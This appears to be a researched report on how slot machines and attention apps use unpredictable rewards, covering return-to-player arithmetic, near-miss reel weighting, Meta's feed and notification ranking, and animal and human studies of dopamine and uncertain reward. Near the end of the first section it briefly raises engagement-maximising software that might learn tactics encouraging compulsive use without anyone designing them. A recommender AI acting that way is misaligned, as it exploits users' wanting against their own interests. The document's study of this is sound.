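# Intermittent reinforcement and engineered compulsion in gambling machines and attention-optimized apps

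## How gambling machines and attention apps work

Intermittent reinforcement means rewarding a behaviour only some of the time. Slot machines pay out this way. Most spins return nothing, some return a little, very few return a lot, and the player cannot tell which is coming. Social media feeds, notifications and many games also deliver rewards unpredictably, which is why people often compare them with slot machines. Some people who spend hours at a machine or on a feed say that they do not enjoy it, or that they want to cut down, but carry on anyway. "Compulsive use" here means persistent use that the person wants to reduce or says is not worth it. It is not by itself a clinical diagnosis.

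If people only pursued what they enjoyed, this would not happen, or at least not night after night. The explanation may lie partly in the person and partly in the product, and the product is easier to analyze.

### One spin

Lucky Larry's Lobstermania is a video slot machine with five reels and 15 lines on which symbols can match. Its workings are unusually well known because Harrigan and Dixon (2009), in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, analysed design documents they obtained through a freedom-of-information request in Ontario. They also played Lobstermania and three other games for about 60 hours.

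The player chooses a stake of 5 to 25 cents a line, up to $3.75 a spin, and presses a button. The game takes numbers from a random number generator, a program that is already running, and converts them into reel positions. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technology Division Technical Policies* (2012) requires the generator to cycle at least 100 times a second, even while nobody plays. Lobstermania's reels have 47, 46, 48, 50 and 50 positions, so five random numbers pick one of 259,440,000 combinations. Designers decide how many positions each symbol gets, and that choice is one source of near-misses. The software then checks each line against the pay table and calculates any prize.

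The player sees the result only after that, and the spinning doesn't affect it. A US patent, *Gaming machine having truly random results*, describes reels that only display what the computer has already determined. Once the game has credited any prize, the start button becomes available and the player can play again.

A spin on a video slot takes about three seconds, which allows 1,200 spins an hour. Harrigan and Dixon timed about 600 an hour on older machines with physical reels. Players on video slots could also stop the reels early by touching them or pressing the button again, which cut a spin to about 1.5 seconds. Britain now bans such shortcuts in online casino games, and the Gambling Commission's *RTS 14* requires at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one online slot game and the next.

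### What the spins cost

Return to player is the share of all money staked that a machine pays back over the long run. What remains is the house edge, so a 92% return means an edge of 8%. The average cost of an hour's play follows directly:

**expected loss per hour = stake × spins per hour × (1 − return to player)**

A player who bets £1 a spin at 600 spins an hour, on a machine with a 92% return, loses £48 an hour on average (£1 × 600 × 0.08). Doubling the speed to 1,200 spins doubles the loss to £96, just as doubling the stake would. At 1,440 spins an hour, the fastest pace that the British online rule allows, the loss is about £115.

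A machine's 92% return applies to every pound staked, including winnings that the player stakes again, but people easily misread it as the share of their money they will get back in an evening. Someone who brings £100 and plays one-pound spins until it is gone will make 1,250 spins on average. *Return to player*, from Britain's Gambling Commission, warns players that an 85% machine will not pay back 85p of each pound staked during a session. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Comprehension of gambling odds* (2022) cites evidence that the return percentage does little to help players understand the likely outcomes or the risk.

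Machines that look the same can also have different returns. Ontario had approved versions of Lobstermania with returns from 85% to 96.2%, and a casino could have placed them side by side. A player staking $1 a spin would lose an average of 15 cents a spin at the lowest setting and 3.8 cents at the highest. IBTimes UK's *Major UK Operators Reduce Slot Returns Following Tax Changes, Analysis Finds* reports that many online slot titles also come with several return settings, from which the operator selects one. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* requires a theoretical return of at least 75%, while Britain sets no minimum for gaming machines.

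A player probably couldn't notice the difference in return, partly because it barely affects hit frequency, the share of spins that pay anything, including less than the stake. In Lobstermania, hit frequency per line is 4.9% on the version with an 85% return and 5.2% on the version with a 96.2% return. It changes much more with the number of lines played. For a version with a 92.5% return, Harrigan and Dixon calculated that a player betting on one line wins something on about 5% of spins, while a player betting on all 15 lines wins something on about 34%.

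Volatility is how widely results scatter around the average, usually measured by the standard deviation of the result of a spin. It is high in machines with rare, huge prizes and low in those with frequent, small ones. Expected losses grow in proportion to the number of spins, but the scatter grows only with its square root, so the house edge gradually outweighs luck as a player keeps spinning. If the £1 machine above has a standard deviation of £4 a spin (an illustrative figure), about nine players in ten will be somewhere between £210 down and £114 up after an hour of 600 spins. After 10,000 spins, or nearly 17 hours, about nine in ten will have lost between £140 and £1,460. These ranges assume that results follow a bell curve. Real slot results are more lopsided but show the same pattern.

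A real player, with one bankroll and no comparison group, has little chance of working out how much a game returns. *Use Of Computer-based Mathematical Simulations To Understand Gambling Games* (Turner, Moin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a simulation in which 2,000 players each took $100 to two versions of the same game, one with a return of 85% and the other 98%, and played until they had nothing left. The typical player's experience hardly differed between the versions, but 54 players reached a balance above $1,000 on the 98% version, compared with 5 on the 85% version.

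### One session

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, sends most notifications as things happen but chooses when to send less urgent ones. On Instagram, it times these for "optimal user engagement and response", according to Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system*. On Facebook, its models estimate whether the user wants a given notification, using signals such as past clicks on that type and the time since the user was last active. They also estimate whether the user will open the app after receiving it, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a system sending fewer but more varied notifications raised engagement.

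The user opens the app to a ranked feed. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how the system handles posts from accounts the user follows. It gathers the posts and removes any that break the rules. A lightweight model then narrows them to about 700. Further models predict what the user will do with each post, and the system scores and ranks about 500. Other systems supply suggested posts and advertisements.

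The predictions reveal more than the steps do. They include how long the user will spend on a post, whether the user will skip it, and whether the user will send it to a friend. One concerns only the first post in the feed: how likely it is to keep the user there for the rest of the session. An older document, Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card* from 2022, explained how such predictions combine. A post rises with the likelihood of each action and with the weight that Meta gives to that action. As a simplified formula:

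**score = (weight of action 1 × its predicted probability) + (weight of action 2 × its predicted probability) + …**

The user looks at an item, then swipes or drags the screen down to refresh, and another appears. The app uses the user's pauses, skips and shares to make later predictions. Nothing in the sequence marks the end of a session, so the user leaves for some other reason, such as a bus arriving, a friend calling or the feed becoming dull.

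A casino keeps stakes minus prizes, so it earns more on a given machine when people bet more or play longer. The Gambling Commission notes in its guidance on monitoring games that online gambling operators record transactions, often in great detail.

Meta's goal is harder to define. The company earns most of its money from advertising, so it gains when people see more ads. Such companies are usually said to maximise engagement, meaning measured use such as time spent, clicks, sessions and return visits. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* describes models that help select the content people are most likely to engage with, but its *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes a ranking that also draws on feedback from user surveys. The system cards omit the weights, so readers can't tell from them how much the surveys offset the other signals.

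### Schedules, wanting and liking

Psychologists call a rule for when a behaviour earns a reward a schedule of reinforcement. The four classic ones are:

- Fixed-ratio: the reward comes after a set number of responses, such as every tenth press of a lever.
- Variable-ratio: the reward comes after a number of responses that varies around a set average.
- Fixed-interval: the first response after a set time earns the reward, and earlier responses earn nothing.
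- Variable-interval: the same, except that the waiting time varies around an average.

A slot machine uses a random-ratio schedule, with the same fixed chance of a win on every spin, so a win is never due and a losing run has no maximum length. Lobstermania, for example, has a 34% hit frequency with all lines in play. At 1,200 spins an hour, a run of ten or more spins that pay nothing will occur about seven times an hour. Textbooks often give the slot machine as the standard example of a variable-ratio schedule, which is nearly right. Haw (2008), in *Random-ratio schedules of reinforcement*, explains the difference with a variable-ratio schedule that rewards every 2.5 responses on average by mixing runs of one, two, three and four. The chance of a reward is 25% on the first response and rises to 33%, 50% and then 100% with each failure, so a gambler on such a machine would be right to think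 after a loss that a win was due.

It is uncertain whether people behave differently under the two schedules. Haw found only one published comparison, a 1980 study in which 20 students bet pretend money. It detected no difference, but it was too small to detect any but a very large one. Some machines also depart from the random-ratio rule. Britain permits "compensated" machines, which change the chance of a prize based on the results of earlier games. Nevada, by contrast, forbids a machine to change how it works based on how much money it has actually kept.

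Apps combine features of two reinforcement schedules. Checking for messages resembles a variable-interval schedule, because a friend's reply arrives when the friend writes it, no matter how often the user checks. Scrolling is closer to a ratio schedule, since each swipe immediately brings up another item and more swipes turn up more good ones. The claim that "the feed is a slot machine" conflates the two, and results from ratio schedules do not automatically apply to the habit of checking a phone.

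Reinforcement schedules don't explain why someone would persist without enjoyment. To explain this, neuroscientists distinguish liking from wanting. Liking is the pleasure felt when a reward arrives. Wanting, or incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, and it can grow even when pleasure doesn't. The brain chemical dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking. On this account, a buzzing phone or a lit start button can draw a person in strongly even when what follows gives little pleasure.

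The distinction also exposes a weakness in systems that learn from behaviour. Instagram's models estimate how likely a user is to enjoy a post, but the signals Meta lists for this estimate are positive actions such as likes, comments and reshares, the time spent on the post, and the type of media. These may be decent evidence of enjoyment for most people on most days, but when someone keeps scrolling and wishes they had stopped, the time they spent will wrongly count as evidence of enjoyment.

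### How far the comparison goes

Gambling machines and attention apps do resemble each other in two respects. The next reward is uncertain and takes almost no effort to try for, and neither product has a natural end, as a film or a newspaper does. The slot machine arguably comes closer to having one, because money runs out and a large win interrupts play. On Lobstermania, a win above $125 froze the machine until an attendant had brought the cash, which took about five minutes.

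Feeds also differ clearly from gambling machines. A feed takes no bets, so it cannot bankrupt anyone in an evening. There is no agreed unit for the time and attention users spend on it, and an hour of scrolling has no return-to-player figure. Its content varies, while slot wins differ mainly in size. Some of that content also has social value. A message from a sister is worth having even if it arrives unpredictably, and someone who checks for it often may be doing exactly what they want.

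Apps look worse than slot machines in how they use a person's history. Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, does not allow the size of a bet, the style of play or a player's history to influence the source of random numbers, and the slot machine offers everybody the same odds. A feed uses a person's history to choose what comes next, so the app can learn what keeps that person from leaving.

We cannot tell from the analogy how much of the persistence comes from design. Animal and laboratory experiments can isolate one feature, such as an uncertain reward or a near-miss, and show that it changes behaviour. But their subjects work for food pellets or small sums over short periods, and do not risk money they need for essentials such as rent. Gamblers' own accounts, including descriptions of the absorbed state they call the machine zone, are the most direct evidence about enjoyment and regret,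 but they cannot establish how common an experience is or what caused it. Operators' records cover every bet by very large numbers of people, but contain no information about whether those people were glad they had bet.

Field experiments that alter a feed or switch off notifications test cause and effect in everyday life, though usually on volunteers and for weeks rather than years. Changes in gambling rules affect whole populations with real money at stake, but several things tend to change at once and some players move to other products. Court cases bring out internal documents that researchers would not otherwise see. These are good evidence of what a company knew and intended, but weaker evidence of how its design affected people, since lawyers on each side pick the documents that help them. Mathematical models and tests of trained systems examine whether software that maximises engagement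 would develop tactics that encourage compulsive use without anyone designing them. A model can show when such tactics would increase engagement, given its assumptions about how people respond, and a test can detect a system using them on simulated or real users.

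## Animal experiments on intermittent and uncertain reward

Psychologists first learned much of what they know about reinforcement schedules from pigeons. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner collected years of experiments in which hungry birds pecked a lit disc for grain while a pen recorded every peck. On a fixed ratio, the birds paused after each reward and then pecked fast until the next one. On a variable ratio, they pecked fast with almost no pauses. On a fixed interval, they pecked slowly at first and sped up as the reward came due. On a variable interval, they pecked steadily at a more moderate rate.

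The difference in speed makes sense because pecking twice as fast on a ratio schedule brings twice as many rewards an hour, while on an interval schedule it brings hardly any more, since food becomes available only after a certain time has passed. Slot machines pay out on a ratio schedule, so faster play brings more wins an hour. It also loses the gambler more money, whereas an unrewarded peck takes a pigeon only a little effort.

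When the experimenter stops the rewards altogether, responding fades, a process called extinction. Animals that earned a reward only some of the time usually keep responding longer than animals that earned one every time. People who call intermittent reward the most addictive kind often have this partial-reinforcement extinction effect in mind. But in some experiments with mice, where a cue simply preceded food, the chance of food on each trial made no difference to how quickly the animals stopped responding to the cue.

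Psychologists have argued for decades about the cause of this persistence. Perhaps the animal fails to notice that the rewards have stopped. A rat that has always found food will notice the first empty dish, but a rat that has found food one time in ten is used to them. On this account the persistence isn't compulsive, and a good statistician would behave in much the same way, because when rewards come at random one time in ten, a run of 28 failures still has a better than 5% chance of happening.

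The main rival, Abram Amsel's frustration theory, is based on emotion. Missing an expected reward is frustrating, and a frustrated animal tends to back off. But under intermittent reward, the animal often continues while frustrated and then gets the reward. It learns to treat frustration as a sign to continue, which keeps it going when the rewards stop for good.

Experimenters can distinguish between the two accounts by switching animals from intermittent reward to reward every time before stopping rewards altogether. The animals should then easily notice when rewards stop, so if their extra persistence comes from failing to notice, it should disappear. In 1962, Herbert Jenkins, working with pigeons, and John Theios, working with rats, each found that the extra persistence remained. Their results favour frustration, or some other lasting effect of the intermittent training, though failure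 to notice may well contribute.

Extinction is an odd model for gambling because a slot machine never stops paying out. The effect may help explain why someone keeps playing through a losing run or keeps opening an app that has gone dull. It is less useful for explaining why people play for years on a machine that pays as it always has.

### Random ratio and early wins

Call the fixed chance of a win on a random-ratio schedule p. For the first win to come on play number k, the player must lose k − 1 times and then win:

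**P(first win on play k) = (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p**

Statisticians call this a geometric distribution, and its mean is 1/p. With p = 0.1, the average wait for a win is 10 plays. The chance of losing the next 20 plays is 0.9^20, or about 12%. After those 20 losses, the expected wait is still 10 more plays.

On a random-ratio schedule with an average wait of 10 plays, the most likely wait is one play. Just over half of all waits end by the seventh play, but a few very long ones raise the average. A variable-ratio schedule with the same average could use runs of 1 to 19 plays, shuffled and equally common. It would never produce 20 losses in a row, but it would also produce fewer quick wins, with 16% of waits ending within three plays, compared with 27% on the random-ratio schedule.

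Haw argues that these early wins and the length of losing runs may matter more to players than the average rate, partly because players can detect them more easily. He made 856 bets on a real machine that paid once in 2.56 spins on average. After a win, the next spin also won more than 35% of the time, compared with 25% in his variable-ratio example.

Haw also compared 428 bets on 10 lines with 428 on 20 lines of one machine. With 20 lines, the share of wins that came on the first spin rose from 28% to 45%, and the longest losing run fell from 12 spins to 7. Players who think buying more lines brings more wins are therefore right, but it also makes them lose money faster.

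When Haw wrote, nobody had tested whether early wins keep people playing gambling machines. But he cites studies of real players whose speed of play and pauses after wins closely resembled behaviour on variable-ratio schedules. The older animal work may therefore be a fair guide to the rhythm of play, even though it used a different schedule.

### The pull of an uncertain cue

Researchers use a procedure called autoshaping to study what attracts an animal in the first place, which response rates don't reveal. A metal lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds, and then food drops into a dish whatever the rat does. Some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the dish and wait. Others, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and sniff, press and bite it. Many researchers treat sign-tracking as a visible form of wanting, or incentive salience.

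Heck, Quertemont and Anselme review the evidence for this reading in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026). Both kinds of rat learn equally well that the lever predicts food. But the lever triggers a surge of dopamine in sign-trackers and little or none in goal-trackers, and blocking dopamine disrupts the learning of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking. Sign-trackers also keep approaching the lever after the food has lost its value to them (*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, 2015).

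Rats are usually more attracted to a lever that leads to food only half the time than to one that always does, even though it predicts less food. Robinson, Anselme and colleagues found in *Initial uncertainty in Pavlovian reward prediction persistently elevates incentive salience* that rats that began with unpredictable sucrose pellets remained more attracted to the lever even after it had come to predict pellets with near certainty. Uncertainty also led rats to approach cues they would normally ignore as too remote from the reward or too risky.

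In earlier work, three of the same researchers varied whether any pellets came (a 50% chance), how many came (one, two or three), or both. Sign-tracking was strongest when both were uncertain, which is also the condition closest to a slot machine, where a spin may win nothing, a little or a lot. In a second experiment, rats that had learned with a predictable reward became more attracted to the lever after the reward became uncertain, so the effect doesn't depend on uncertainty at the start.

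None of this shows what the rats enjoyed. Researchers can measure liking in rats, for instance by filming the mouth and tongue movements that a sweet taste produces. Robinson and colleagues instead measured approaches to the lever and nibbles at it, which are signs of wanting. The claim that uncertainty raises wanting without raising liking relies on other experiments, which altered dopamine directly. Heck and colleagues describe mice that cannot make dopamine and would starve surrounded by food. When helped to eat, the mice eat normal amounts and still prefer sugar to blander food. So an animal can like food without wanting it, but it remains an inference that uncertainty increases wanting alone.

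The theory of incentive salience also doesn't explain why uncertainty should strengthen a cue's pull, and it naturally predicts the opposite, as Heck and colleagues acknowledge. They add that animals offered a choice almost never prefer an uncertain reward to a certain one. Uncertainty may act as a challenge that raises stress hormones and makes the animal try harder. Anselme (2025) similarly argues that attraction to a cue and the energy an animal puts into its behaviour are separate processes, and that uncertainty contributes to the energy. Alternatively, an unreliable cue may make animals explore, which in the wild might help them find a better predictor of food.

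Other researchers cite animals that prefer variable schedules to fixed ones, so the claim about choice needs qualifying. The kind of variation probably matters. Animals often avoid variable amounts of food but accept variable delays, apparently because some of the delays are very short. A variable-ratio schedule sometimes delivers a reward after a single response, so animals may prefer it because they like quick rewards. That would fit Haw's emphasis on early wins better than it would fit a general taste for uncertainty.

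### Dopamine at even odds

In *Discrete Coding of Reward Probability and Uncertainty by Dopamine Neurons*, Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003) proposed a neural reason why gambling might appeal even to people who lose. They trained two monkeys to associate different pictures with a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of getting juice two seconds later, and meanwhile recorded the activity of 188 dopamine neurons.

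The neurons fired briefly when a picture appeared, and more strongly if juice was likely. They fired again when juice arrived, more strongly if it had been unlikely. Both responses fit the view that dopamine signals reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The new finding was that average activity also climbed during the two seconds between the picture and the juice. The climb was largest when the chance of juice was 50%, smaller at 25% and 75%, and absent at 0% and 100%. At 50%, 29% of the neurons showed a significant increase, compared with 9% when juice was certain. The climb was also larger when the possible amounts of juice differed more.

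Fiorillo and colleagues suggested that this extra dopamine could contribute to the rewarding properties of gambling. The monkeys' behaviour gives the idea less support, because they licked more in anticipation as juice became more likely and looked keenest when it was certain.

Zack, Featherstone and colleagues (2014), in *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli*, compare this finding with a commercial slot machine that paid something on about 46% of spins, close to the odds at which the monkeys' neurons were most active. But slot machines also vary the size of the prize. Playing more lines can bring the hit frequency closer to 50%, but it makes results less volatile, according to simulations that Turner and colleagues review. The monkeys' neurons responded to uncertainty about both whether a reward would come and how large it would be, so the experiment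 doesn't establish whether playing more or fewer lines would raise dopamine more.

Researchers also dispute whether the climb signals uncertainty at all. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) argued in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* that it could be an artefact of averaging over trials. Suppose juice comes with probability p, and the monkey has learned to expect that much on average. The prediction error is 1 − p when juice arrives, which happens with probability p, and −p when it doesn't, which happens with probability 1 − p. Over many trials, the errors average to zero.

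They don't cancel in recordings of dopamine neurons, however. These neurons fire only two to four times a second at rest, so they have much more room to speed up than to slow down. Their firing rises by about 270% for a positive error but falls by only about 55% for a negative one. If negative errors appear in the recording at a fraction d of their true size, the average becomes:

**p × (1 − p) − d × (1 − p) × p = (1 − d) × p × (1 − p)**

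This value is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, just like the activity that Fiorillo and colleagues recorded, even though no neuron is signalling uncertainty. The formula covers only the moment when juice is due. To explain the rise in activity before that moment, Niv and colleagues used a learning model in which each error moves a little earlier on successive trials, from the juice back towards the picture. Averaged over trials, these errors form a ramp. With d set at one-sixth, their simulation closely resembled the monkey data.

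Another finding also supported their view. The ramp shrinks or disappears when a gap separates the end of the picture from the juice, even though the monkey should be at least as uncertain in that case, because it also has to judge when the juice is due.

In *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty*, their 2005 reply, Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz reanalyzed their recordings. If the ramp consisted of errors left over from earlier trials, it should be higher after a rewarded trial than after an unrewarded one. They found no significant difference in 51 of 54 neurons. They also saw apparent sustained increases within single trials. The ramp grew with the spread of possible rewards while the response to the reward itself stayed the same, which the model would not predict. These findings count against that particular model, but the reply does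 not explain the effect of the gap.

Later experiments found that the concentration of dopamine itself ramps up when animals are about to act or reach a reward. Lloyd and Dayan's *Tamping Ramping* (2015) offers several explanations, including uncertainty about the timing of an action and an effect on how vigorously the animal moves. So dopamine can ramp for reasons other than uncertainty about reward.

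The dispute does not undermine the weaker claim that a reward keeps producing prediction errors as long as it stays unpredictable. Even an animal that has learned the odds perfectly cannot predict the next outcome. In the monkeys, juice that was less than certain still triggered a burst of dopamine activity after thousands of pairings with its picture.

### Rats that gamble

If unpredictable reward keeps stimulating the dopamine system, long exposure might change it, as drugs do. Rats given repeated doses of amphetamine tend to become more active with each dose, an effect called sensitisation. Several experiments have tested whether a gambling-like schedule can produce the same heightened response in rats that have never had the drug.

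Zack and colleagues describe an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which rats pressed a lever for saccharin in 55 daily one-hour sessions. The fixed-ratio group earned it on every 20th press, and the variable-ratio group earned it after a varying number of presses that averaged 20. When both groups later received a small dose of amphetamine, the variable-ratio rats moved roughly 50% more than the fixed-ratio rats. The groups did not differ after a saltwater injection.

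Zack and colleagues removed the lever. A light came on, and sugar water followed with a probability that differed between groups. In their first experiment, with eight rats in each of four groups, the 50% group moved more after a standard dose of amphetamine than both the group that always got sugar after the light and the group that got sugar with no light to predict it. The overall difference among the four groups was marginal. In a second experiment with a revised dosing schedule, the 50% group responded more than those two comparison groups to a final low dose, but not to the higher doses. The 25% group was the most active in the later high-dose sessions. The researchers wrote that the second experiment did not consistently support their hypothesis. There is reasonable evidence that variable reward has an effect, but little evidence that 50% odds have a special effect.

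Amphetamine tests are still very different from gambling, but the rat gambling task comes closer. A rat chooses among four holes that give one, two, three or four sugar pellets when it wins. When it loses, it gets a time-out, which leaves less of the 30-minute session for earning pellets. The holes with bigger rewards carry heavier penalties, so a rat does best with the two-pellet hole and badly with the three- and four-pellet ones, as most rats learn.

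Michael Barrus and Catharine Winstanley, at the University of British Columbia, added lights and sounds to the wins, with more elaborate displays for bigger prizes, but kept the odds, prizes and penalties the same. They reported in 2016 that rats in this version chose the risky holes more often. A later analysis from Winstanley's laboratory suggested that these rats learned less from the time-outs that followed losses, which may partly explain their riskier choices. This evidence is more directly relevant to casino design than the dopamine recordings, because designers choose the lights and sounds separately from the odds.

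Past exposure to uncertainty may also affect choice. In one experiment, some rats spent 56 sessions earning saccharin on either a variable-ratio or a fixed-ratio schedule, while others received it unpredictably without working for it. All the rats then played the rat gambling task without special sounds. The fixed-ratio rats and the passive rats preferred the better holes throughout. The eight variable-ratio rats started with the same preference but lost it after about 20 sessions. This suggests that working for an uncertain reward affects later choices in a way that merely receiving one does not. But the groups' choices at the end of training did not differ significantly when compared directly, so the result needs a larger replication.

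### From rats to people

Tests in people are fewer and mostly more modest. In human versions of autoshaping, researchers often track whether participants look at the cue or at the place where a picture of a coin will appear. Some people look more at the cue. When researchers repeated one such measure after four months, it identified sign-tracking reliably but goal-tracking poorly. Heck and colleagues think it is too early to say that people divide into stable types, and suspect that some null results have stayed in unpublished dissertations.

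Experiments on attention offer better support for an effect of uncertainty. Participants search for a target shape while one of the other shapes appears in a colour that signals a reward. They should ignore the coloured shape, but colours linked to uncertain rewards distract them more than colours linked to certain ones, even when this harms their performance. This resembles the rats' attraction to the lever, though the distraction is brief and has little consequence. In a human counterpart to the work on lights and sounds, Mariya Cherkasova, Winstanley and colleagues reported in 2018 that people made riskier choices in a laboratory gamble when such effects accompanied wins.

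Sensitisation is harder to test in people, because nobody can ethically assign volunteers to months of heavy gambling. Zack and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which men with gambling problems released more dopamine after amphetamine than healthy men did. Sensitisation would produce this result, but the men may have differed before they ever gambled. People dependent on drugs usually release less dopamine than healthy people in such tests, so the parallel with drug addiction is imperfect.

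Heck and colleagues extend the argument to apps, citing suggestions that infinite scrolling and unpredictable notifications keep prediction errors high. The animal experiments make this plausible, but none tested anything like a feed.

A rat never ends a session with less than it started with, as a casino customer can. Real losses might stop some people sooner than any rat, while others keep betting to win the money back, and a task without losses cannot reproduce either effect. The rats were also often hungry and had little else to do in a bare box, whereas most people who gamble have alternatives. Only a minority of regular gamblers develop a serious problem.

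People also have beliefs about the odds, and they can learn the odds from a sign on the machine instead of from thousands of plays. These beliefs may protect someone who understands that every spin has the same negative expected value. They can also harm a player who thinks a win is due after 20 losses and raises the stake, which increases the expected loss.

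## Laboratory experiments on near-misses

A near-miss is a loss that looks close to a win, such as two jackpot symbols on the line and a third just above or below it. A slot machine player learns nothing about the next spin from a near-miss, unlike a basketball player, who learns how to adjust the next shot after hitting the rim. Near-misses might still encourage people to keep playing, and manufacturers have built machines that show more of them than evenly weighted reels would.

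### How machines produce near-misses

On old mechanical slot machines, the physical reels set the odds. Three reels with 22 stops each give 10,648 combinations, so a jackpot had to come up at least once in 10,648 spins on average. In 1984 Inge Telnaes obtained a patent on a way around this limit. A computer draws a random number from a longer list, called a virtual reel, and each number on the list corresponds to a stop on the physical reel. Several numbers can correspond to the same stop, so stops that look equally likely often have different odds.

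Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, gives the layout of one such reel, with 22 physical stops and 64 numbers on the virtual reel. The Double 7, a high-paying symbol, occupies two of the 22 stops, but only two of the 64 numbers point to it. Each Double 7 has a blank on either side, and four numbers point to each of those blanks. When one of the blanks lands on the line, the player sees a Double 7 just above or below it.

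| | If all 22 stops were equally likely | True odds |
|---|---|---|
| Double 7 on the line | 2 in 22 (9.1%) | 2 in 64 (3.1%) |
| Double 7 just above or below the line | 4 in 22 (18.2%) | 16 in 64 (25%) |
| Double 7 anywhere in the window | 6 in 22 (27.3%) | 18 in 64 (28.1%) |
| Three Double 7s on the line, if all three reels were like this | 1 in 1,331 | 1 in 32,768 |

The player sees the symbol about as often as on an evenly weighted reel, but it appears off the line eight times for every time it lands on it, compared with twice on an even reel. Three in a row are about 25 times rarer than a player would expect from watching the reels.

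Harrigan calls this heavy weighting of the neighbouring blanks "clustering". A virtual reel doesn't require it, since a designer could give each neighbouring blank just one number. On another reel he describes, which has 72 numbers, one top symbol appears next to the payline ten times as often as on it.

### What regulators have allowed

Nevada approved virtual reels in 1983, over objections from manufacturers. Bally's Nevada distributor wrote that the reels would visually mislead players. A lawyer for IGT, another large manufacturer, said that showing extra jackpot symbols beside the payline would be false advertising, but that IGT would want to do it too if the state allowed it. IGT later acquired the Telnaes patent. The casino company that asked for approval argued, correctly, that virtual reels made bigger jackpots possible. But the four later games for which Harrigan found jackpot sizes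 all paid 1,000 credits or less on a one-coin bet, which a casino could easily afford on a machine with 10,648 combinations.

The manufacturer Universal got into trouble in 1988 for a different technique. Its software first determined whether a spin had lost, then picked a losing combination from a table to display, often one with jackpot symbols on the payline. Harrigan (2008) recounts in *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics* that Nevada ruled this unacceptable in 1989 but accepted near-misses above and below the payline that came from virtual reels. Nevada now forbids a "variable secondary decision" that affects the displayed result. Clustering is allowed because the display follows directly from the random draw, although the player can't see the difference.

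Ontario's 2007 draft standards also allowed clustering on single-line games, as long as jackpot symbols appeared next to the line no more than 12 times, on average, for each time they landed on it. Both of the reels above would have met that limit. The stricter Australian and New Zealand standards of the same year prohibited displays that improperly indicated a near-miss. Queensland had banned intentionally designed near-misses by 2015.

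### From Skinner to the 30% figure

In 1953 Skinner suggested that almost hitting the jackpot makes a person more likely to play again, at no cost to the machine's owner. Because three bars pay well, the sight of bars becomes rewarding in itself, so two bars and a lemon are somewhat rewarding too. Psychologists call a stimulus that gains value in this way a conditioned reinforcer.

In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) argue that this theory is out of date. Later research found that to become a reinforcer, something generally has to predict a reward, not just appear alongside it. A near-miss on a random machine doesn't predict a win. Two cherries on the first two reels do make a win more likely, but only until the third reel stops.

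Early experiments were inconclusive. Strickland and Grote reported in 1967 that more people kept playing when winning symbols appeared mainly on the early reels than when they appeared mainly on the later ones. But those who continued played about as many spins in both groups. Reid tried to repeat the result in 1986, once with cards and once with a simulated slot machine. The slot machine version showed a difference in the same direction, but neither result was statistically significant. Reid also thought that a moderate number of near-misses would work best, because players would start to ignore them if there were too many.

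Kassinove and Schare seemed to confirm this in 2001. Their participants played a simulated four-reel machine for money, with near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins depending on the group. After 50 spins, the wins and near-misses stopped, and participants could keep playing for as long as they liked. From that point, the 30% group played 10.3 spins on average, the 15% group 5.9 and the 45% group 6.7. The difference between the 30% and 15% groups is about 0.44 standard deviations, or four to five spins, which take less than 15 seconds on a video slot.

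Researchers still cite 30% as the near-miss rate that best keeps people playing, as in the recent simulation study *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*. The evidence for this figure is thin. In all three of Kassinove and Schare's groups, the standard deviation was larger than the mean, so a few very persistent players could have produced much of the difference between groups. The test phase also contained no near-misses, which is an odd way to test whether they keep people playing. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three similar experiments in which people played for points. Only one found that the near-miss rate affected persistence, and the most effective rate in that experiment was 66%.

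A 2003 experiment by Côté and colleagues looks stronger, because one group continued to see near-misses after the wins had stopped. That group played significantly longer on a video lottery terminal than a group that saw neither wins nor near-misses. But Pisklak and colleagues noticed a flaw in the first phase, when players could still win. It contained 12 near-misses and nine wins, and a near-miss came just before every win, so a player who had just seen a near-miss had a 75% chance of winning on the next spin. Anyone who learned to keep playing after a near-miss was therefore responding to a pattern that real gambling machines don't have.

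### Unpleasant but motivating

In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Clark, Lawrence and colleagues asked people how near-misses felt. Participants played a machine with two reels of six symbols each. On some trials the participant chose a symbol on the left reel, and on others the computer did. The right reel then spun, and the participant won 50p if it stopped on the same symbol, which happened on one trial in six. On two in six, the matching symbol stopped one place from the payline (a near-miss), and on the other three it stopped further away (a "full-miss").

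Forty volunteers rated each result. When they had chosen the symbol themselves, they found near-misses less pleasant than full-misses but reported a stronger wish to keep playing. Both differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, as calculated from the reported test statistics. The increase in the wish to play came mostly from trials where the symbol stopped just past the line. When the computer had chosen the symbol, near-misses did not increase the wish to play.

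Another 15 volunteers played in a brain scanner. Near-misses produced more activity than full-misses in the ventral striatum and the right anterior insula, two areas that also responded to wins. People with a stronger insula response tended to report that near-misses had a bigger effect on their wish to play, and to score higher on a questionnaire about mistaken gambling beliefs. These correlations are very uncertain because they come from only 15 people.

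The striatum and insula responded to near-misses whether or not the participant had chosen the symbol, but the wish to play rose only when they had. Activity in these "win" areas therefore can't be enough to produce the urge, which complicates reading the study as an example of wanting without liking, the pattern that incentive salience predicts. Clark and colleagues suggest that players mistake a near-miss for a sign of growing skill, which would make sense only if they felt they had some control.

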